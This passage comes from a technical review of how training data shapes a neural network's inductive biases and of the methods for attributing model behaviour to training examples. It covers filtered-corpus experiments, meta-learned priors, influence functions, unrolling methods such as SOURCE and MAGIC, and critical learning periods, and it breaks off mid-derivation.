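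The evidence for hierarchical structure is stronger than the evidence for learnability. The only language that failed was the only one without hierarchy, but it was also outside C-RASP. k-Dyck, which is also outside C-RASP, gave a lower loss than 1-Dyck, which is hierarchical and within C-RASP. This comparison is also confounded, because 1-Dyck has two symbols and the other languages had 128.

A lower loss shows that a model learned faster, but not necessarily that it prefers some rules over others. The BLiMP grammar test gives more direct evidence that the models generalise differently. Training on any of the four formal languages, even ww, improved the overall score, while an extra phase of English did not. Scores on some of the individual grammar tests fell after training on k-Shuffle Dyck, so the resulting bias did not suit all of English grammar.

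Hu and colleagues also looked for the components responsible for the benefit. After the bracket phase, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training on English, they tested the network with only those heads active, then with only random sets of the same size. The network did much better on both loss and grammar with the bracket heads than with the random sets, though not as well as with all its heads. The model had apparently reused parts of what it had learned from brackets.

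### Distilling a prior into a network

Hu and colleagues chose data they hoped would produce a useful bias. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) started from an explicit prior and tried to transfer it to a neural network. Their prior came from a model by Yang and Piantadosi that describes formal languages with a few basic operations, such as joining two strings or repeating one. The prior gives a higher probability to languages with shorter descriptions.

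McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning. In each round, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from one language, and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network so that a new copy would learn that language better. The aim is to find initial weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{L\sim P}\left[\ell_L\big(U_L(\theta)\big)\right]$$

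where $P$ is the prior over languages, $U_L(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a short period of ordinary training on language $L$, and $\ell_L$ is the loss on new strings from $L$. Ordinary pretraining minimises the loss of the current weights, while meta-learning minimises the loss after further learning. The network was an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time, and meta-learning lasted 25,000 rounds.

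In tests on 56 formal languages, the network learned from about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian model. The same LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023) then trained the LSTMs on English that parents had spoken to their children. Their preprint reports perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On the full 8.5 million words, the distilled network did only slightly better than the ordinary one (19.67 versus 19.75). The gap was wider for much smaller networks trained on one thirty-second of the text (51.2 versus 57.4). This fits the idea that a prior matters more when data is scarce, although large networks with very little text benefited less. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that such networks need more English to adapt the weights they learned from artificial strings.

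The preprint also tested two predictions. Because the formal languages included repetition, the distilled network should handle repeated structures in English better, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", and it did in most of the 12 tests. The languages also included strings that contain two copies of the same sequence and, as predicted, the distilled network gained more from seeing a sentence twice in a row. On one of the broader grammar tests, its advantage nearly disappeared without the repetition items, with scores of 0.733 and 0.732. This pattern is better evidence of a specific learned bias than the overall perplexity is.

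### Which bias did the network acquire?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, question whether McCoy and Griffiths had transferred a preference for simple languages. They suggest that meta-learning instead gave the network reusable mechanisms, such as a counter. To distinguish between these explanations, they built 5,000 formal languages of varying complexity and changed how often the network encountered simple or complex ones. If the network were acquiring a preference for simple languages, showing it complex ones more often should have hurt its performance.

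They found that networks could do equally well without a training set that favoured simplicity. This test is less decisive because, as they note, their "complex" condition actually favoured medium complexity. More surprisingly, meta-learning on a single language could help as much as meta-learning on all 5,000, provided that the language required a useful mechanism. A prior concentrated on one language should have made other languages very difficult to learn. The benefit disappeared with a related architecture that could not develop counters.

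*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that meta-learning only gives the network better initial weights. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout learning, but the LSTM only minimises its loss on the training strings. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language for only six to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55, the loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, especially for languages in which most of the test strings were new.

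They also criticise the measure of success, which compared only the 25 most frequent strings. One of the test languages consists of some number $n$ of As followed by the same number of Bs. Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks on it and checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right point:

| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | Original score (maximum 1) | Largest $n$ with the correct ending |
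|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

A network that had learned the rule exactly would have succeeded at every length up to the limit of 1,000. The original score reached its maximum without a matching improvement in counting, which supports the criticism of the measure. But the network did more than memorise, since after training on strings with at most four As, it could predict the correct ending for strings with many more. An imperfect counter, like the one Goodale and colleagues propose, would explain both the success and the failure.

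The dispute is partly about words. Initial weights that change which rule the network learns can carry an inductive bias even if the loss contains no prior. There is good evidence that meta-learning changed how the LSTM learns, but much weaker evidence that the LSTM acquired the intended preference for simplicity. Prolonged training may also reduce the advantage.

### Removing a construction and its relatives

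In filtered-corpus experiments, researchers remove a whole type of sentence from the training data, train a new model, and check what it fails to learn. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) applied this method to phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are rare and look ungrammatical because "a" normally goes with a singular noun.

Misra and Mahowald removed every genuine instance of the construction from modest amounts of training text, and language models trained on that text still learned it. They then examined related constructions and concluded that the models had generalised from those. "A few days" is a plausible example, since it also combines "a" with a plural noun.

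A model can acquire a behaviour without the training examples that most resemble it, so looking only at those examples may not reveal where a preference came from. Removing related examples as well as the closest matches gives a better test, provided that the researchers know which examples are related.

Misra and Mahowald call the approach "controlled rearing." Unlike comparing existing models, it lets the researcher decide how the training sets differ, so a reliable difference in the results must come from that change. The same is true of Qin and colleagues' three versions of the copying exercise and of Hu and colleagues' imitation strings. These experiments are strong evidence that data can produce a learned bias with no change to the architecture.

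### The need for a suspect

Each of these experiments began with a hypothesis about which data mattered. Qin and colleagues tested centre-embedded sentences because linguists had long argued that they are important for learning grammar. Hu and colleagues chose bracket languages using two mathematical theories, and Misra and Mahowald needed to know which constructions might be related to the rare one. A source of bias that nobody had thought of would have remained in every version of the training data, so comparing the versions could not have revealed its effect.

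Even when an experiment succeeds, it may be unclear which property of the training sentences caused the effect. McCoy and Griffiths chose their languages for simplicity, but the same languages also gave the network practice in counting, and further experiments were needed to show that this practice might have caused the effect. Qin and colleagues similarly found that the effect of centre-embedded sentences depended on how varied those sentences were.

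Testing many hypotheses this way takes a lot of compute. Hu and colleagues note that even adjusting the details of a formal language requires pretraining a new language model for each setting. They tried four vocabulary sizes for k-Shuffle Dyck, found that the one in their main experiments was not the best, and expect better settings exist. To study a large model trained on ordinary web text, researchers would first need a way to narrow billions of examples down to a few categories worth removing.

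## How can one estimate what a training example did to a model?

The most direct way to find out what a training example did is a retraining test that omits only that example, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Let $\theta^\star$ stand for the weights learned from the full training set, $\theta^\star_{-m}$ for the weights learned without example $z_m$, and $f$ for whatever the researcher measures, such as the loss on a test sentence. The effect of removing the example is then

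$$f(\theta^\star_{-m})-f(\theta^\star)$$

Screening a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Even that might not be enough, because two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one example. Researchers therefore either average over many random seeds or fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the removal is the only difference. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 100 random subsets of the data, with five to 100 runs per subset, solely to check a method that needs less computation. This took up to 10,000 runs for one experiment.

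Most of the methods that use less compute start from a very small change in an example's importance. One can use calculus to find the effect of such a change without training the model again.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang first applied them to machine learning in 2017. The derivation assumes that training has found the one set of weights with the lowest average loss. Write the average loss over $N$ examples as

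$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)$$

At the minimum, the gradient is zero: $\nabla J(\theta^\star)=0$. Now change the importance of example $z_m$ from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=0$ is ordinary training and $\varepsilon=-1$ removes the example. The best weights become a function of $\varepsilon$, and the gradient must still be zero at the new minimum:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla L(z_m,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

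Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)=0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Each entry gives how fast the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves, so the Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The weights need to move only a little in a sharply curved direction before the other examples' gradients balance the change, but they may have to move a long way in a nearly flat one.

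Solving for $d\theta/d\varepsilon$ and extrapolating to $\varepsilon=-1$ gives the estimated change in the weights:

$$\theta^\star_{-m}-\theta^\star\approx\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

The researcher usually wants the change in $f$, which follows from the chain rule:

$$f(\theta^\star_{-m})-f(\theta^\star)\approx\frac{1}{N}\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

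The product $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ is the same for every training example, so once researchers have computed it, they can score each example by computing its gradient and doing one multiplication.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and must fit the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $L(x,\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best estimate is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 changes the estimate to 2, a change of −2.

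The influence function gives a different result. The gradient of the loss on 10 is $4-10=-6$. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so $H^{-1}=1$, and the predicted change is $\tfrac14\times1\times(-6)=-1.5$.

The gap comes from using a straight line to approximate a curve. If the value 10 has importance $1+\varepsilon$, the best estimate is

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\frac{16+10\varepsilon}{4+\varepsilon}$$

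The slope of this curve is 1.5 at $\varepsilon=0$ and rises to about 2.67 at $\varepsilon=-1$, because each reduction in the importance of 10 leaves less total data, so the next reduction moves the estimate more. The influence function uses the initial slope for the whole removal, which amounts to dividing by four examples even though only three remain.

With 1,000 examples, the same calculation would understate the effect of a removal by only 0.1%. The error becomes large again when we remove a large share of the data. If we take out both 3 and 10, the influence function predicts a change of −1.25, which is half the true change of −2.5.

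### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Fitting a mean is unusually easy because there is one best answer and the calculation reaches it. A neural network can have many equally good sets of weights, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them, so the Hessian may have no inverse. The Hessian is also very large, with a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

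Practical methods approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without writing the Hessian down. They also add a small number $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal so that the inverse exists, which is called damping. Many replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, $G$, which includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. For common losses, $G$ never has negative curvature.

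In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested the estimates on image classifiers of different sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy also depended on weight decay (a penalty on large weights), how the researchers approximated the inverse Hessian, and which test image they chose.

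Two years later, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts. Approximating a curve by a line, as in the example of the mean, contributed relatively little when they removed one example. So did the approximate inverse. Most of the disagreement came from three differences between retraining and what the formula describes:

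- Retraining starts from the original initial weights, while the formula describes a change that starts from the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the trained ones.
- Retraining from the trained weights also continues to fit the rest of the data, which changes an unfinished network whether or not an example is missing.

They concluded that influence functions approximate something other than retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ stands for the weights at which training stopped, the PBRF for removing $z_m$ is the set of weights that minimises

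$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac{1}{N}L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ penalises changes in the network's output on training example $i$. It is a Bregman divergence, the part of the change in loss that a linear approximation leaves out. The middle term favours a higher loss on $z_m$, and the last term keeps the weights near $\theta^s$. The PBRF therefore describes the trained network after it has been adjusted to do worse on one example while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

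The table shows how well influence estimates for networks trained on handwritten digits agreed with three ways of measuring the effect on test loss. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
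|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiment covered only 20 removed examples per network, so the individual correlations are rough, but the difference between the first and last columns is large. Bae, Ng and colleagues disagree with Basu, Pope and Feizi about depth, because they found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of error in their own tests. Both papers found that weight decay improves the match between the estimates and retraining.

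Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many practical uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is poorly suited to studying how an inductive bias developed. To find out whether a preference would have developed without certain sentences, a researcher needs to know how training would have gone without them, and the PBRF starts from the model after training has ended. A close match between a formula and the PBRF is therefore not evidence that the formula can recover the history of the bias.

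### Scaling up to language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended the method to language models with 810 million or more weights. The main obstacle was the curvature matrix, which they approximated with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix would still have a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that block using two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. These matrices have two million entries in total and are easy to invert. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along each of the directions they define.

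The estimate is then a sum over layers. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, and using the notation of this section for the formula in *Usable XAI* (2024), it is

$$\sum_{l}\nabla_l f^\top(G_l+\lambda_l I)^{-1}\nabla_l L(z_m)$$

where $l$ runs over the layers. As before, everything to the left of the training example's gradient needs computing only once for each test example. The search still requires a gradient for every candidate in the training data.

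Grosse, Bae and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF. This tests whether their approximation of the curvature is sound, but not whether a language model retrained without the highest-scoring passages would behave differently. Bayesian influence functions, a later method, avoid inverting the curvature matrix by sampling weights near the trained ones.

### Following an example through training

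A second family of methods uses the steps of training as well as the final weights. The simplest is TracIn, by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Suppose that one training step uses only example $z_m$ and moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)$. The loss on a test example $q$ then falls by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$$

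The product is positive if the two examples pull the weights in similar directions, so that training on one helps with the other. An ideal version of TracIn would add up these products over every step that used $z_m$. Saving the weights at every step is usually impractical, so the practical version adds them up over a set $C$ of checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_m,q)=\sum_{t\in C}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$$

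TracIn requires no Hessian, and researchers can reduce the computation further by using only some of the layers. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that TracIn's checkpoint approximation assumes training visits each example once between checkpoints. The paper also notes that TracIn can overestimate the influence of unusual examples with very large gradients, and it proposes unlearning as another way to estimate influence.

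Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that TracIn takes the training set as fixed and divides the change that occurred during training among the training examples. A more basic difference from retraining, then, is that TracIn does not estimate what would have happened with different data.

The four numbers from the earlier example illustrate the difference. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value in turn. If the order is 10, 1, 2, 3, the estimate becomes 5, then 3, 2.5 and 2.75. Without the 10, it would end at 2.125, so the lasting effect of the 10 is only 0.625, although it moved the estimate by 5 when it was processed. TracIn's calculation, applied to the estimate itself, gives 5. If the 10 comes last instead, it moves the estimate by about 3.94, and its lasting effect is the same size. The influence function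 of the mean is the same for both orders.

To calculate the lasting effect, one has to follow the change through the later steps, which researchers call unrolling. If training uses $z_m$ at step $s$ and ends at step $T$, the effect of skipping it is approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla L(z_m,\theta_s)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $t$, and later steps multiply from the left. In the example with four numbers, each factor in the brackets is one half, so three later steps reduce the initial change of 5 to 0.625.

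These factors are important for studying learned biases because a learned bias changes what a model learns from later examples, and $H_t$ describes how a later batch's gradient changes when an earlier example has shifted the weights. TracIn has no corresponding term.

Exact unrolling is expensive because it needs the weights from every step. In 2024, the largest network for which Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient $\bar g$ and the average Hessian $\bar H$ as constant within each one. For segment $\ell$, with $K_\ell$ steps and an average step size of $\bar\eta_\ell$, it uses

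$$\bar S_\ell=\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell),\qquad \bar r_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\left(I-\bar S_\ell\right)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$$

The vector $\bar r_\ell$ is the change in the weights that results from leaving the example out during segment $\ell$, and $\bar S_\ell$ determines how much of an earlier change survives the segment. The estimated change in the final weights is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell$$

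Multiplying this by $\nabla f$ gives the change in the measured quantity. How much of an earlier change remains at the end of the segment depends on the curvature. In a direction where the product of curvature, step size and number of steps is 5, less than 1% remains, compared with about 90% where the product is 0.1.

With a single segment, SOURCE closely resembles a damped influence function. With two, it can represent pretraining followed by fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function cannot do this because it assumes the final weights are best for both datasets together. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE with six checkpoints on networks with up to 120 million weights. They report that it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for networks that had not finished training or had been trained in several stages.

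### Scoring the predictions

If the aim is to predict retraining, one can also learn the prediction from retraining itself. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name of datamodels. A researcher trains networks on many random subsets of the data, records the measured quantity for each, and fits a simple function to the results. A linear datamodel has the form

$$\hat f(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$$

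where $S$ is the subset and $\tau_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. It describes the average behaviour of networks trained on such subsets, which makes it useful for comparing learning algorithms, as a method called ModelDiff does. The many training runs usually make it impractical for large networks.

The same idea provides a common test for other methods, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers choose random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$, train a network on each, and compare the true results with the predictions that a method makes by adding up its scores for individual examples:

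$$\text{LDS}=\rho\left(\{\hat f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M},\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, and researchers usually average the result over many test examples. A method with a high LDS correctly ranks subsets by how much they help the network on a given test example.

The score is a limited guide to how well a method can trace biases. It measures only the ranking, so a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. It also uses random subsets. Removing a random 1% of a training set leaves about 99% of its centre-embedded sentences, but a researcher looking for the source of a grammatical bias might want to remove them all. Adding up the scores of individual examples can then give a very inaccurate estimate. If either of two similar sentences is enough for the model to learn something, removing one has no effect, so both can score zero even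 though removing both would matter.

Bae, Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They removed the highest-scoring training examples, retrained the network, and checked whether it now misclassified a test example it had previously got right. This test is closer to what someone tracing a bias would do.

### Differentiating the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact derivative, without approximating the Hessian or dividing training into segments. It treats the entire run as one function of the importance of each training example, with the initial weights and data order fixed. Its REPLAY algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it reloads the weights and the batch, calculates how the importance of each example in the batch affected the result, and carries the remaining derivative back to the previous step. Adding up these contributions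 gives the derivative for all training examples at once.

REPLAY saves only some training states and recomputes the others. For a run of $T$ steps, this takes about $T+T\log T$ steps of computation and memory for about $\log T$ states.

MAGIC's predictions are far more accurate than those of earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training set of an image classifier, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the other methods, including one that used EK-FAC, did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, because it still extrapolates along a straight line, as the influence function of the mean does.

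Ilyas has since repeated the test with other coauthors. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found an LDS of 0.91 for MAGIC on the same kind of image classifier with 1% of the data removed, and 0.78 with 5% removed. MAGIC scored above 0.99 in both cases on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories.

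MAGIC's main drawback is that every measured quantity requires another backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried to cover 500 test examples with only 50 passes. One pass can measure any weighted combination of test examples, so they looked for combinations from which they could reconstruct the results for individual examples. With 1% of the data removed, their best method had an LDS of 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model, well below the scores from 500 separate passes.

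| Method | What the estimate describes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | A network trained without the example | At least one training run per example |
| Datamodel | The average result of training on a random subset | Many training runs before the first prediction |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | An adjustment to the trained network (the PBRF) | One curvature estimate, then a gradient per training example |
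| TracIn | The change in test loss when training used the example | Gradients at every checkpoint |
| SOURCE | The average effect of removal over random batches | EK-FAC's cost multiplied by the number of checkpoints |
| MAGIC | The effect of removal in one particular run | Three to five training runs per measured quantity |

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights given to training examples changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a variant that is can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point was often enough. The attribution then leaves out the data from those steps, so it could miss the source of a bias that forms very early.

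### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why unrolling often disagrees with retraining. They removed an example from a single training step, left everything else unchanged, and compared the result with unrolling's estimate. They divided the errors into those from a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, those from approximations in the calculation, and those from hardware and rounding, which were small.

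The largest mismatch involved the optimiser. Earlier formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most current models are trained with AdamW, which scales each update using running averages of past gradients and their squares. An example can therefore keep affecting updates after the step that used it. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that also tracks the effect through these averages. The table gives the Spearman correlation between its estimates and the measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes, $\eta$) reported for each network.

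| Network | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the percentage improvements can be misleading. For the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, the correlation rose sixfold but was still close to zero.

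Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. Larger steps make each approximation worse, and errors accumulate over the steps that follow. Estimates were nearly perfect for examples used just before the end of training, even at the higher learning rates. Some of the error may also have come from approximating the Hessian and, for the larger networks, following only a random selection of the weights. MAGIC's high scores suggest that the straight-line approximation can work well when the derivative is exact and training is smooth.

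Their practical advice is about choosing training data, but much of it applies to attribution in general. The formula should match the optimiser, and it is safer to predict an example's effect a few steps ahead than at the end of a long run. The best number of steps depends on the learning rate. In one experiment, it was five at a rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. They also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On two small networks, the correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

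Someone investigating where a bias comes from can't always follow this advice. The sentences of interest may come early in a long pretraining run, where the errors have the most steps to accumulate, and lowering the learning rate would produce a different model from the one being studied.

### A change in output or a change in preference

Every score described above depends on the choice of $f$, and most published tests use the loss on individual test examples. Suppose $f$ is the loss on the question "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A training sentence could lower this loss by making "zebras" more probable, or by teaching the network that questions often begin with "do". Even a perfectly accurate score would not show that the sentence had made the network more likely to follow the main-auxiliary rule.

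To trace the preference, the measured quantity has to compare the two rules. One possibility is

$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p_\theta(M_k)-\log p_\theta(F_k)\right]$$

where $M_k$ and $F_k$ are the first words that the main-auxiliary and first-auxiliary rules give for held-out question $k$. Anything that makes both words more likely by the same factor cancels out. If "do" is the main-auxiliary answer to half of the questions and "don't" is the answer to the rest, a general tendency to begin with "do" should largely cancel as well.

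This still measures only what the network does now. To test for a learned bias, researchers would first fine-tune the network on an ambiguous training set, as in the comparison of checkpoints, and then measure $f$. The attribution method would have to follow the effect of a pretraining sentence through both pretraining and fine-tuning. SOURCE can do this approximately, and MAGIC could do it exactly if both stages are smooth. MAGIC would need only one backward pass, because the average over all $K$ questions is a single quantity.

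Smoothness may be hard to achieve in the most interesting cases. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, changing 1% of the copied statements could noticeably affect which rule the networks learned. Near such a tipping point, the derivative for the original dataset may poorly predict the effect of changing the data. MAGIC's high scores are for predicting losses on individual test examples, so they don't show that it could predict a switch between rules.

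## Does an example have the same effect at every stage of training?

Most attribution methods give a training example one score for each quantity that researchers measure. Influence functions don't account for when the network saw the example, while TracIn and SOURCE add up its estimated effects at different stages of training. If an example helps at one stage and harms at another, a single score cannot show the change.

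If learned biases exist, an example's effect must depend on what the network has already learned. It is less clear how much the effect varies over training, and whether attribution can measure that variation.

### Critical learning periods

The earliest evidence comes from experiments that temporarily altered the whole training set. In biology, a critical period is a time early in life when a temporary sensory problem can do permanent damage. For example, covering one of a kitten's eyes during this period can permanently impair its sight.

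Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a cataract in an image classifier. They shrank photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. The network trained on these blurred images for a varying number of epochs (passes through the training set), then on sharp images for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp images. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. The network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, and blur that came much later did little or no harm.

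The kind of alteration mattered too. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail. The effect of blurring resembles a learned bias, since earlier images changed what the network learned from later ones. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of two equally good rules a network tends to learn.

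To look for a cause, they measured Fisher information, which describes how much a network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. It rose quickly at first and fell once accuracy levelled off, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. After training on blurred images, the network relied most on its last layer. It could shift back to its middle layers only if the sharp images came early enough.

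Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found the same behaviour in much simpler networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Two pathways, like two eyes, contribute to one output. Suppose a feature has strength $S$ in the data and the pathways currently contribute $k_a$ and $k_b$. If pathway $a$ has $D$ layers, the weight $p_a$ in its last layer changes at the rate

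$$\tau\frac{dp_a}{dt}=q_a^{D-1}\,(S-k_a-k_b)$$

where $q_a$ is the weight in each earlier layer and $\tau$ sets the timescale. A pathway learns faster as its own weights grow, and both stop learning once they jointly account for the feature. Blocking pathway $b$ early therefore lets pathway $a$ learn the feature first, which leaves nothing for $b$ to learn. Blocking it late has almost no effect. The early advantage matters more in deeper networks, because $q_a$ is raised to a higher power.

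Kleinman and colleagues also trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. This training set is ambiguous because many completions fit the known entries. Training on another matrix first could make the network worse at predicting the missing entries if unreliable features from the first task were enough to fit the known entries of the second. This experiment is closer to a test of learned bias than the blur experiment.

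The damage may not be permanent, however. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch, reaching less than 0.005 after 100 epochs. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when the sharp images arrived almost closed the gap in accuracy. Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, so a shrinking rate cannot be the only cause. Pawlak suggests that a low constant rate can also leave a network stuck.

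Training first on only 1,000 sharp images did more harm than the blur, but resetting the learning rate removed that harm entirely. Pawlak also blurred the images in only some of the ten classes. The network then confused these classes with the others, although its overall accuracy could remain high. Pawlak concludes that this selective damage is harder to detect and that resetting the learning rate repairs less of it. A learned bias that affects only certain inputs could be similarly hard to notice.

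The Alignment Project, a research programme of UK AISI, asks which capabilities have critical periods and which a model can learn at any time. It also asks whether a model acquires most of its goal-like representations during critical periods. It cites work by Achille and colleagues as some evidence that early training shapes inductive biases irreversibly, but adds that systematic research is lacking. Pawlak's results give reason to doubt that the effect is irreversible, at least in small image classifiers. Neither set of experiments can answer the question about goals, and blurring every image is too crude to show which examples matter when.

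### Measuring influence at every checkpoint

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how the influence of individual examples changed during training. Classical influence functions are poorly suited to this because they assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of an early checkpoint. The paper instead used the method introduced in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

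The Bayesian influence function (BIF) considers many slightly different versions of a checkpoint. If the versions that do well on example $i$ also tend to do well on example $j$, then giving $i$ more importance should help with $j$. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ and $\theta_t$ the checkpoint's weights. Each nearby set of weights $\theta$ gets a probability proportional to

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell_k(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2\right)$$

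The sum favours weights that fit the training data, and $\gamma$ determines how strongly the distribution favours weights close to the checkpoint.

Raising the importance of example $i$ by $\varepsilon$ multiplies each probability by $\exp(-\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta))$, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the average loss on example $j$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

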